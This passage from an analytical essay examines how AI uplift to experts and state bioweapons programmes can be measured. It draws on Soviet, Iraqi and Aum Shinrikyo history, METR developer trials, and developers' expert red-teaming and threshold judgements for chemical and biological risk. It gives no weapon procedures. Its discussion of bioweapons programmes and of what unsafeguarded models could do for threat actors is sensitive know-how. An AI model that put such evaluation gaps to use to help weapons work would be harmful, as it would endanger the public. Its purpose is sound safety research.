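One reading of this history is that management, secrecy and politics limited these programmes more than a lack of knowledge did. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that even a programme with the right information and expertise can fail, because its organisation determines whether people can use what they know. Hymans compares the difficulties with those of any large scientific project, where highly trained people have to cooperate and need independence, resources and clear goals. These are hard to provide in complete secrecy. Hymans adds that the governments and groups that most want these weapons are the least likely to succeed, because they treat their scientists badly.

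If that is right, AI should give a state programme little uplift. A model could not have removed the KGB from Soviet laboratories, got Iraqi officials to promote people on merit or made Asahara more patient. It might even have made matters worse by giving a leader who didn't understand the science more projects to approve.

Comparing the programmes supports this reading less than it seems to. According to Hymans's summary of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, Iraq, South Africa and Aum all used management methods similar to the Soviet Union's, but lacked its long history of research in the relevant sciences. Only the Soviet Union succeeded by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's definition. Bad management cannot explain that difference if all four were badly managed in the same way. Expertise is an obvious alternative explanation, though the Soviet Union also had many more people and much more time.

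The management explanation is also partly about knowledge. Secrecy hurt Soviet science because people could not ask one another for help. A scientist forbidden to speak to the laboratory next door could have asked an AI model a general question, if the security service allowed it. The model could not have supplied the other laboratory's unpublished results, so it would have replaced only some of the lost conversation. AI might still help people in a secretive organisation more than people in an open one, because they have fewer colleagues to consult.

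A second reading is that these programmes lacked a small number of people with the right experience. Aum is the best example, but Iraq also sought expertise abroad. Smithson reports that two of its weapons staff attended a British scientific conference in 1988, hoping to meet researchers from Britain's biodefence institute. The CIA believed that foreign scientists travelled to Iraq in the late 1980s to help the programme. Iraq would have had little reason to take these risks if it already had all the knowledge it needed.

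Comparing Aum with the anthrax letters also seems to support this reading. If the FBI is right, one suitable specialist succeeded where Aum, a wealthy organisation with thousands of members, failed. But the specialist also had a professional laboratory and access to the material, so nobody can say how much of the difference was due to knowledge.

A shortage of specialists implies large uplift only if a model can replace what they would have contributed, and the "hands-on feel" Danzig describes is tacit knowledge. A model would also have to help with more than one problem. Suppose a project has to overcome four independent obstacles and has a 20 per cent chance of overcoming each, so its overall chance of success is 0.16 per cent. Removing one obstacle raises that to 0.8 per cent, while doubling the chance at all four raises it to about 2.6 per cent. For a group with as many problems as Aum,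 moderate help with everything would therefore be more useful than a perfect substitute for one specialist.

On balance, the management reading fits the Soviet and American programmes better, and the specialist reading fits Aum better. Iraq had both problems. This suggests that technical advice would do relatively little to raise a large state programme's chance of eventually producing a weapon, but could do more for a small group whose scientists come from a neighbouring field. The history is a poor guide to how much advice would speed up a programme, because it records when a programme started and what it eventually produced, but seldom how long its scientists spent stuck on problems that good advice could have solved.

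### Few and unusual cases

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book explains five programmes using eight factors, three inside the programme and five outside it. With more factors than cases, many explanations will fit equally well. Alexander Montgomery, another contributor to the 2016 roundtable, asked for a table comparing every case on every factor. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that a table might oversimplify the complex interactions between factors. That is fair, but it also means nobody can separate the effect of management from that of expertise.

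The evidence on non-state attackers is even thinner. Bleek says that Aum and the 2001 letters are the only two known cases of non-state actors trying to make and spread airborne biological weapons or anthrax. Aum was a bizarre religious group, and the letters were probably the work of a professional with exceptional access. Bleek warns against generalising from Aum and expects that some future groups may be less inept.

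Historians can also study only the programmes that came to light, often by chance or under pressure. No senior Soviet scientist defected until 1989. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had made biological weapons, after years of United Nations inspections. Much of the evidence about Project Coast emerged because South African police arrested Basson in 1997 on suspicion of dealing in ecstasy, and soon afterwards found trunks of the project's documents at an associate's home. Programmes that stayed hidden may have been better run than these, or so small and unsuccessful that nobody noticed them.

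Former participants supplied much of the detail, and they may find it easier to blame their superiors than their own lack of skill. That could make management look more important than it was. Political interference is also easier to remember and describe than a gap in someone's knowledge, especially if that person never noticed it.

The choice of cases also affects what this history can show. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley left out a 1984 salmonella attack in Oregon by followers of the religious leader Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, because the group had not developed a weapon capable of causing mass casualties. That makes sense in a book about weapons programmes, but a sample limited to very ambitious projects will contain many failures and show little about what skilled people could do if they aimed lower.

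All these cases are also old, and biology has changed since. Introducing the roundtable, Lynn Eden asked whether Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's conclusions would still hold after the arrival of precise gene editing. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a largely sympathetic summary of the book, expresses doubt that the barriers will survive future advances in biotechnology. George Mason University reports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's answer that new tools, including AI, create new problems that take new expertise to solve.

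That answer fits many past technologies, but it is less certain for a tool that can also advise on the problems it creates. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does not treat the historical barriers as permanent either. When Montgomery suggested that governments might let hostile states waste their money on biological weapons, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objected that "what is unachievable in one context may be achievable in another".

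## Why is uplift to experts harder to measure?

Historians can rarely tell how much good advice would have sped up a weapons programme, but an experiment could measure how much it speeds up harmless work. The experiment would have to measure more than how many people succeed, which was the main measure in the laboratory trials with novices.

### Four meanings of expert uplift

A model might save an expert time, fill gaps in the expert's knowledge of a neighbouring field, do the work of a specialist the team lacks, or help a team reach a result that no human team would reach without it. People call all four "expert uplift", but each needs a different measure. The table illustrates them using a structural engineering firm.

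| Meaning | Example | What to measure | Who to compare with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saving time | An engineer designs a footbridge in four days instead of six | Hours taken to reach a fixed standard | Similar engineers without the model |
| Filling gaps in a neighbouring field | A bridge engineer designs a timber roof | Quality of the roof design | Bridge engineers without the model, and timber specialists |
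| Replacing a missing specialist | A firm with no acoustics expert designs a concert hall | Quality of the whole team's design | Teams with no expert and no model, and teams with a real expert |
| Reaching a result no human team would | A team designs a longer span than anyone has managed | Whether the design works and is new | What the best teams could have done in the same time |

If every engineer in a trial produces a sound footbridge, the success rate shows no uplift, even if those with the model finished two days sooner. Saving time can also allow a project to succeed when it would otherwise have failed. For example, if a project takes three years but the money runs out after two, a model that cuts the time by a third could allow it to finish.

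Time savings are hard to define because people change what they work on once a model makes some tasks faster. METR (2026) gives the example of a software engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day on documents and half on code changes. A document always takes an hour, while a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. With AI, the engineer's daily output rises from 4 documents and 0.8 of a code change to 4 of each.

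A day's work from before AI would now take 4.8 hours, a gain of 67 per cent. A day's work with AI would have taken 24 hours without it, a gain of 200 per cent. The gain in the value of the work lies between these, and METR puts it at 124 per cent under one simple assumption about how documents and code combine. An expert who says that AI makes them three times as fast may be thinking only of the tasks they now choose because AI is good at them.

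To test whether a model can replace a specialist, a trial needs a group of teams with a real specialist, as well as groups with the model and with neither. Suppose that 20 per cent of teams with neither a model nor an acoustics expert succeed, compared with 35 per cent of teams with a model and 70 per cent of teams with an expert. A trial without the expert group would show that the model raised the success rate by 15 percentage points, but not that this was less than a third of the improvement an expert provides.

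It is hardest to test whether AI has helped experts achieve something no human team could do without it, because that claim also covers teams that never tried. If five comparison teams fail, a sixth might still have succeeded. The research group Epoch AI faced a version of this problem in a study of 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's public coding project. It asked AI judges to estimate how long each contribution would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By the judges' estimates, 8 per cent of the contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026 contained more than 24 hours of work, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. No engineer could do that much in a day without AI, but Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or something different.

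### Developers who thought they were faster

Some of the best evidence on uplift to experienced professionals comes from software, where researchers can safely study people's real work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

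The tasks took the developers 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent longer. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed that it had cut it by 20 per cent. Among outside forecasters, economists predicted a cut of 39 per cent and machine-learning experts predicted 38 per cent.

The developers' expertise seems to have been part of the reason. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well, and they reported that the tools lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues think AI could still considerably speed up work on unfamiliar code. The same developers might therefore have saved time on someone else's project, so a trial of time savings within a speciality cannot replace a trial in a neighbouring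 field.

The developers predicted reasonably well how long tasks would take, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, and the trial relied on their own records of hours worked. But they misjudged how long the same work would have taken under the other condition. Specialists who red-team a model make the same kind of judgement when they say it would save an expert meaningful time. The trial shows that experienced people can get even the direction of uplift wrong, though one trial with 16 developers cannot show that experts always overestimate it.

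Surveys have the same weakness. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. Looking back to March 2025, respondents estimated a gain of 1.3 times, although the trial found a slowdown at about that time. The survey and the trial covered different people and used different measures, so both results could be right. METR's own staff, many of whom probably knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

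### The follow-up trial

In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, and together they supplied more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new developers took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference.

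METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

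Another progress report from METR (2026) says that more recent models probably do speed developers up. That conclusion rests partly on what developers told METR, and this kind of evidence was misleading in 2025. The withheld tasks are somewhat better evidence, since developers gave up paid work to avoid doing them without AI, but this shows a strong preference for AI rather than how much time it saves. All these results also concern tools from 2025, so they are weak evidence of how large the gain is now.

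The opposite bias is also possible. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. People who have lost the habit of working unaided may be slower without AI than they were before they had it, so the measured difference would exaggerate how much AI had improved on their original performance. Both biases could affect a trial that tests biologists who use models every day on their own work.

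### Too few experts, and too much variety

Because experts vary so much in experience and speed, a trial of them needs many participants. By a common rule of thumb, a trial that should detect an effect four times out of five needs this many people in each group:

*16 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²*

Suppose a model saves everyone 10 hours on a long task. If people's times have a standard deviation of 20 hours, each group needs 64 people. If it is 40 hours, each group needs 256. With that larger spread and only ten people in each group, a trial could reliably detect only savings of about 50 hours or more. Gupta and colleagues list a 2024 trial by Anthropic that split 30 experts between three groups and found no significant uplift, but a trial of that size could easily have missed a useful gain.

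Comparing each expert's work with and without AI removes some of this variation, but experts may also differ in how much they gain. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated an average speedup of 6 per cent across METR's second trial and 25 per cent for the developer who gained most. Picking out the highest of many estimates can exaggerate such differences, but a small average could still hide large gains for a few people, who may be enough to carry out an attack.

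Specialists are also scarce and busy. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues about a study of legal work that recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much. A biology trial that replaces senior specialists with doctoral students could overstate uplift, because the students have more to learn, or understate it, because they may not recognise the model's best suggestions. Volunteers may also try more or less hard than an attacker would. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that incentives can greatly affect how well participants perform.

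Experts may score near the maximum without AI help, which leaves little room to measure improvement. A harder task leaves more room, but fewer people are qualified to attempt or grade it.

### Comparing experts with their normal working conditions

The usual comparison group has the internet without AI, but most scientists also have colleagues, a laboratory and specialised software. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that human baselines in AI evaluations need more rigour and transparency. An expert's baseline is especially hard to specify. If a trial stops experts from phoning a colleague, the model may get credit for answers the colleague would have given. The measured uplift would then be too high for a well-staffed laboratory, though it might be about right for an insider who can't safely ask anyone.

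Some of the studies that Paskov and colleagues discuss let the comparison group consult human experts or use alternative software, which is more realistic for many professionals. But ordinary software increasingly includes AI. In METR's first trial, developers could use search engines when AI was not allowed, and some of those engines used AI in the background. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also warns that AI in search results and online material can help a comparison group without anyone breaking the rules. When the comparison group gets this help, the difference between the groups is smaller than the full effect of AI.

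Short trials can also miss gains that take months to appear. A scientist may first lose time learning to use a model, then save time half a year later by avoiding a bad line of research. A one-week trial would record mostly the loss. Becker and colleagues found no clear sign of learning over developers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, but that is only about a week of full-time work.

Longer trials give participants more time to talk to colleagues, so advice from a model can spread to the comparison group and reduce the measured uplift. They also produce less data from each expert, because a single serious project could take as long as 100 two-hour tasks.

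### Hard work to judge and dangerous work to set

A grader can mark a novice's laboratory work by checking whether the cells are alive, but marking an expert's plan for something new requires knowing whether an untried idea would work. Graders who know less than the participants may reward a confident mistake or reject a correct but unfamiliar idea, so a model that improves the writing more than the science could appear to give uplift. Using the leading specialists as graders would help, but they could not then be participants.

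One of the Active Site trial's authors, writing for METR, makes a similar point about teams of experts working on new designs. Measuring success in novel research is harder than checking whether someone followed an established procedure. Researchers could not responsibly test a new weapon to check the graders' judgments. Research with possible harmful uses also requires more careful oversight.

Harmless proxy tasks may lack what makes the dangerous task difficult. Much harmless work is well documented, so a trial could underestimate uplift on work that has no public instructions because experts need little help with the proxy, or overestimate it because the model learned the proxy's answer in training. One practitioner in the study by Paskov and colleagues said of an unrealistic cybersecurity task, "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?"

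Governments can set some realistic tasks in secret, but outsiders then cannot check the results. Another practitioner complained that even developers' published reports often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took an exam or wrote a plan. The time limit matters a lot for experts, because a short one tests their speed rather than their ability.

The models also keep changing. Paskov and colleagues describe a study in which a model began to refuse more requests after an update, though its name stayed the same. If participants use different versions, a researcher may mistake a difference between versions for a difference between people. Even if the version stays fixed, a result can be out of date by the time it appears. According to METR's article on the Active Site trial, a developer typically has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and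 planning its release. Just recruiting busy specialists could take longer than that.

### State programmes

Uplift to a state programme is also hard to measure because governments keep the baseline secret. A researcher would need to know what the programme's scientists could already do, which tools they had and where they were stuck. Academic scientists can stand in for the programme's staff, but they can usually discuss their work with colleagues, so they don't face the limits on communication that shaped several past programmes.

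Evaluators would also need to measure uplift to an organisation, which may differ from uplift to its individual scientists. Suppose a programme needs ten years, of which its scientists spend four solving technical problems and six waiting for equipment, approvals and test results. If a model doubles the speed of the technical work, the programme takes eight years. A trial of individual scientists would show their technical work taking half as long, but the programme's total time would fall by only a fifth. The organisation could also gain more than its average scientist if the model solved one problem that was holding everyone up.

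Estimating individual uplift from an organisation's output takes a lot of guesswork, even at an open company. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used economic models to infer that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. An outsider studying a secret weapons programme would not even have a figure for the organisation's output.

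### Matters of cost and matters of principle

With more money, researchers could overcome many of these difficulties by recruiting larger groups, setting longer and harder tasks, and giving the comparison group realistic colleagues and software. In METR's article, however, the Active Site author says the main obstacle to more trials is a shortage of skilled staff, not money, and considers trials of expert teams feasible. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is fairly easy once the participants are in place.

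The same is still partly true of finding people to work without AI. The developers and tasks missing from METR's second trial seem to have been a minority, so the technology publisher O'Reilly goes too far in concluding from METR's experience that controlled measurement is now nearly impossible. METR suggests shorter experiments, possibly with higher pay, and fixed tasks that participants cannot withhold. But these options will become less useful if working without AI becomes so unusual that nobody can say what a normal unaided expert would do.

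Paskov and colleagues rate nine difficulties by how specific they are to language models in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), a RAND working paper. They consider recruitment and task design familiar problems, for which methods from other fields remain largely adequate. They give their highest rating only to the problem of a model changing during a trial. A developer can solve that by keeping one version available, but a six-week trial can't show what a model will do for someone over six months, however well funded the trial is.

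Other limits would remain even with unlimited money and time. If only 50 people in the world have the relevant speciality, researchers cannot recruit 256 of them for each group. A trial can measure how much a model helps law-abiding experts, but not how a malicious expert would use it. A government might assess its own scientists in secret, but it could not randomly give a model to some foreign weapons programmes and withhold it from others.

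These limits matter least for measuring how much time a model saves experts or how well it fills gaps in their knowledge of a neighbouring field, because researchers can study both with ordinary scientists on harmless work. Testing whether a model can replace a missing specialist is harder, but possible if enough real specialists exist for the comparison. No trial can establish whether a model enables something that no human team would achieve, because it would have to include every team that might have tried.

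## How have AI developers tested for uplift to experts?

OpenAI published a randomised trial with trained biologists in January 2024. Most of the recent public evidence comes from Anthropic, which relies mainly on specialists' opinions of its models and much less on comparing experts with and without access to a model.

### OpenAI's trial of experts and students

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone wrote answers to the same five research tasks in a supervised session of up to five hours. A specialist with a doctorate in virology scored the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model, and a second specialist checked the scores.

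| Measure | Experts' gain with GPT-4 | Students' gain with GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, out of 10 | 0.88 points | 0.25 points |
| Completeness, out of 10 | 0.82 points | 0.41 points |
| Innovation, out of 10 | No clear gain | No clear gain |
| Time taken | No clear saving | No clear saving |

None of these gains was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. But with 25 people in each group, the trial could detect only very large effects, of about 0.8 standard deviations or more by the rule of thumb for sample sizes. If the experts' accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the model would have had to add 1.6 points for the trial to detect a gain, almost twice what OpenAI observed. OpenAI warned against relying on significance tests here, because they mainly limit false alarms, and missing a real danger could be much worse.

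The experts gained over three times as much accuracy as the students, as one would expect if skilled people benefit first. But nobody can tell how much of the difference came from scientific training, because the groups also differed in other ways. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version. About 10 per cent of the students' conversations included a refusal or a technical error, compared with 1 per cent of the experts'. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, and about half of them used language models every day, which very few of the experts did.

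People with access to the model saved no time, possibly because each task took only 20 to 30 minutes and they tended to write longer answers. An expert might still save a lot of time on a project that takes weeks.

OpenAI limited the trial to known threats because it thought models would help with those before they could help with new ones. OpenAI's threshold for experts concerns new threats, so the trial could not have shown whether a model had reached that threshold.

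### OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's CB-2

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in biology if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could make a dangerous agent from start to finish when connected to laboratory equipment, with no human involved. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a model at the High level. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, when staff or thieves might have access even though the public does not.

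Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns a well-resourced team trying to develop a new chemical or biological weapon that would normally have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if using it would let the team do all the work without that specialist. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updates this threshold, so verdicts on models from before and after the change may not be strictly comparable.

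Of the four kinds of expert uplift, CB-2 covers replacing a missing specialist. OpenAI's Critical level instead covers any help an expert needs to produce something new. A model could therefore reach Critical by filling a virologist's gaps in a neighbouring field, without replacing a world-leading specialist.

Neither threshold directly measures how much time a model saves. Suppose a model let a team of weapons scientists finish in three years instead of six, but the team still needed its leading specialist. That would be a large uplift, but the model would not cross CB-2. A model can therefore be below a developer's expert threshold and still be very useful to experts.

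### Substantial help below the threshold

In its June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

That description seems to include state programmes, so the statement is unusually direct about actors whom trials with novices don't cover. But it is a judgement, and "significantly" could mean anything from saving a few months to succeeding at a project that would otherwise fail. It also assumes a model without its safeguards, so it describes what an attacker might gain if they stole a copy or the safeguards failed.

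Two months earlier, Anthropic had combined expert red teaming of Claude Mythos Preview with two uplift trials, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic biological scenarios. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the model's system card, this was the first model that Anthropic assessed under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on overall risk. The June assessment fits that approach, since Anthropic restricted access to some advanced biology capabilities in Mythos 5 without declaring that the model had reached CB-2.

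### What a median rating can establish

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a further round of expert red teaming. Specialists worked with the model on catastrophic scenarios, then rated how much it had helped, on the scale from 0 to 4. They also rated each scenario's feasibility from 0 (fundamental errors across several steps) to 3 (a credible plan from start to finish).

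The biologists gave the model a median rating of 2 for uplift, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the new model the same or lower. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist.

A median of 2 means that at least half of the biologists thought the model would save an expert meaningful time. This is evidence that skilled people can learn something from a model, since specialists can recognise advice that would have saved them a trip to the library or a call to a colleague.

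But the rating doesn't measure how much uplift the model gave, because nobody did the same work without the model. A rating of 2 could also mean that the model saved a virologist an afternoon or that it let the virologist do a chemist's work. These kinds of help have different consequences, and the median doesn't show which one the raters had in mind.

The biologists might have overestimated the model's help, as the software developers in METR's first trial did, or underestimated it if they forgot how long a literature search used to take.

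A median also hides the ratings that matter most for CB-2. If nine experts rate a model at 2 and a tenth receives an insight that only a few people in the world could have provided, the median is still 2. The highest rating is more informative, and Anthropic reports that nobody gave a 4, but this is weak reassurance when the panel is small. If none of ten experts gives a 4, up to about 26 per cent of similar experts could still do so, using a 95 per cent confidence limit.

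The three chemists' ratings show how much one person can change a small panel's result. Two gave the model a 3 and one gave it a 0, so the median is 3, which would make the model look better at chemistry than at biology. If one of the two had given it a 0 instead, the median would have been 0. The chemists may have disagreed because of their specialities, how they questioned the model or how strictly they used the scale, but three people are too few to separate these explanations.

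Comparisons between models are more reliable. A biologist who rated both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 probably used roughly the same standard for each, so differences in strictness between raters matter less. These ratings support Anthropic's view that the newer model was not a large advance in this respect. They cannot show how much more helpful either model was than the internet, or how much less helpful than a real specialist.

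The experts considered most of the scenarios largely feasible, but they had helped to create them, so a feasible plan might have come more from the expert than from the model. Anthropic also had its own STEM Fellows, who have scientific backgrounds, attempt a similar exercise for the first time. Their plans received only marginal feasibility ratings, and the fellows said they had needed their own subject knowledge to ask questions that produced useful answers. This suggests that the experts contributed a good deal, although the two groups differed in more than expertise.

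The ratings may also be too low, because Anthropic suspects that some weaknesses were more pronounced in the helpful-only version that the experts used than in the released Mythos 5.1. Testers may therefore have to choose between a model that refuses some of their questions and one that answers less well.

### Generalists who did as well as specialists

Anthropic also tried to test more directly whether a model can make up for missing expertise. It worked with the Frontier Design Group on a defensive planning exercise in which five PhD biologists each teamed up with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to write a research plan for protecting a crop from a hypothetical disease. Two pairs included a plant disease specialist, and the other three included a general microbiologist. The same independent graders scored all five plans.

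The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure and received the highest score for innovation. Anthropic and the Frontier Design Group concluded that generalists using the model had largely closed the expertise gap. The specialists kept a small advantage because they noticed technical details that the model had missed.

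This result is weaker evidence that a model can replace a specialist than it seems, because every team had the model. Without generalists and specialists who worked unaided, we can't tell whether the model closed the gap between them or whether there was much of a gap to begin with. The invented scores below show how either could produce the same result.

| | Specialist teams | Generalist teams | Gap |
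| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the model | 72 | 70 | 2 |
| Without it, if the model closed the gap | 68 | 40 | 28 |
| Without it, if the gap was already small | 62 | 60 | 2 |

In one case, the model adds 30 points to the generalists' score and only 4 to the specialists'. In the other, it adds 10 points to both without replacing anyone. The gap between the two groups' scores would also have been small if the graders could not recognise good work in this field, regardless of how much the model helped.

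Five teams are too few to show whether the specialists did better. If specialist knowledge made no difference, the two specialist teams would still take the top two places one time in ten, because there are ten possible pairs among five teams. Even that result would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The graders' failure to tell the teams apart is therefore weak evidence that the teams were equally good.

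The exercise also did not test the kind of specialist that CB-2 describes. Anthropic wanted to know whether generalists could match world-leading specialists, but it describes the five biologists only as having doctorates. A model that brings a microbiologist close to an ordinary specialist might still be a poor substitute for one of the best in the world. Anthropic could therefore be right about CB-2 even if the model did well in the exercise.

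Seven of the nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. This is hard to interpret, because they may have meant only that they could not have done it in 16 hours.

The wording was clearer in later exercises with Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on that model's system card, quotes results from two scenarios with 16 participants each. In one scenario, 13 participants said that completing the task within 16 hours would have been impossible without the model, and in the other, 14 said so. The graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.

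Sixteen hours is two working days, so the estimate implies that Mythos 5.2 made the teams about seven and a half times as fast, if the 15 days refer to a team of the same size. But the estimate is the graders' guess about work that nobody did, and the increase since Opus 5.5 could partly reflect differences between the exercises.

None of the reports so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the highest-rated one overall came from a team with specialists in the scenario's field. Saving 13 days is less useful when graders consider the plan mostly unworkable. An expert could perhaps repair such a plan in much less than 13 days, but the exercise ended too early to test this.

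### A model against 57 skilled people

One of Anthropic's tests compares models with a much larger group of people. Since 2018, Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, has given the same sequence-design task to 57 of the strongest American candidates in machine learning for biology. Participants receive numerical scores for a set of biological sequences without being told what the scores measure. They then predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones to score as high as possible. The data are unpublished, so a model cannot have learned the answers in training.

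Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 eight attempts, which Dyno graded the same way as the human attempts. In prediction, the model scored above the 90th percentile of humans, and one attempt beat the best human score. In design, it passed the lower of Anthropic's two benchmarks, the 75th percentile, but Anthropic does not report that it passed the higher one, the best human score. Anthropic concluded that the model matches the top performers in the American labour market on this kind of task.

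The model worked alone, so the result does not measure uplift to the 57 people. A specialist using the model might do far better than either would alone, or might accept its answers and do no better than the model. But a test of the model alone is more relevant for CB-2 than for other kinds of uplift, because a team without a computational biologist would want to know whether the model can do that person's work. The model apparently can do this short task.

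A model that does well on a task that takes a person two or three hours is still far from replacing a leading scientist. The task comes with clean data and a clear measure of success, whereas a specialist on a real project often has to decide which data to collect. Anthropic calls the test an early indicator that is "necessary but insufficient" for judging whether a model can design new sequences. The human scores also date from 2018, and some participants might have done better with today's ordinary software.

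The test may have underestimated the model because it allowed so little computing. Mythos 5.1 had two hours, one specialised processor and a million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. At Anthropic's prices for Mythos 5.2, a million tokens cost at most $40, excluding the processor. If a specialist's time costs $150 an hour, each human attempt cost $300 to $450. An attacker with a large budget could spend more than $40 on the model.

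Anthropic did run a version with a 24-hour limit and twice as many tokens, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. But the model also received eight graded reports from earlier attempts by Mythos Preview, so the improvement could have come from the extra computing, the examples or both. Running the original task with several different budgets would show whether the scores were still rising when the model ran out of tokens.

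Anthropic at least published the limits on its testing. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compared developers' reports, found that none adequately described the conditions under which testers had tried to draw out a model's abilities. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether a model did poorly because it was weak or because it had too little time.

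### The decision on CB-2

In deciding whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed CB-2, Anthropic gave less weight to its automated tests, which it considers necessary but not sufficient, than to the weaknesses noticed by experts and non-experts who worked with the model. They found that the model was good at combining and extending published work but seldom had new ideas. It usually accepted the user's framing of a problem, however poor, and was too optimistic until someone challenged it. It sometimes misreported what a paper had concluded, and its plans could ignore limits on staff and laboratory space.

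A skilled user can partly correct some of these weaknesses. Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their work. This observation is some of the best available evidence that experts may get more than novices from the same model, although it didn't come from a controlled comparison. It also explains how a model can be very useful to an expert without replacing one, since a team that needs a specialist to notice the model's mistakes still has to recruit that specialist.

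The public evidence supports Anthropic's conclusion. A model that rarely produces a new idea is unlikely to replace someone a team would recruit for their originality, and the ratings, though flawed, do not contradict this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reached the same conclusion about a model only modestly different from Mythos 5.1.

The conclusion is stronger than the process behind it, which relied on the impressions of a small number of people, including only three chemists. Anthropic holds the judgement "with some uncertainty". Small panels are tolerable when a model is far from a threshold, because most experts will notice its obvious shortcomings. They become a serious problem close to the threshold, where the answer may depend on which specialists were available.

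Outside organisations helped carry out these tests, but Anthropic weighed the results itself. The Frontier Design Group ran the planning exercise and Dyno graded the sequences. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) also names Frontier Design and METR as pre-release testers. None of this amounts to an independent verdict on chemical and biological risk. The system card for Mythos 5.1 includes METR's findings on the model's ability to do AI research, but no comparable outside assessment of whether the model had crossed CB-2.

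Outside experts could assess the evidence independently without publishing anything dangerous. SecureBio has reviewed one of Anthropic's recent risk reports, which cover all of the company's models together. A similar review could accompany the system card for each major release. The reviewers would need to see the unpublished evidence and question Anthropic, but they could limit their public statement to whether they agreed. Their review would show whether people with no stake in the release interpret the panels' ratings and comments as Anthropic does, although the panels themselves would be no larger.

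Even an independent reviewer would need to know what counts as crossing the threshold. Anthropic set benchmarks in advance for its sequence-design test, but it has not said what median rating or planning exercise result would mean that a model had reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold, but asks what higher number would have done so and doubts that these methods will catch a decisive advance beforehand. If Anthropic judges each release mainly by its improvement over the previous model, it could approve a long series of small improvements that together amount to replacing a specialist.

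## What better tests for experts have been proposed?

Several published proposals are meant to improve on small panels of specialists by changing how a trial compares people, which results should lead a developer to act, or who checks the evidence.

### Comparing experts with themselves

One published proposal uses a crossover trial to account for differences among experts. Each expert would do one task with only the internet and another of similar difficulty with the internet and a model. Half would use the model on the first task and half on the second. The researchers would also group participants by degree and years of experience. They might then find, for example, that postdoctoral researchers with two to five years' experience finish a routine laboratory task in 40 per cent less time with a model.

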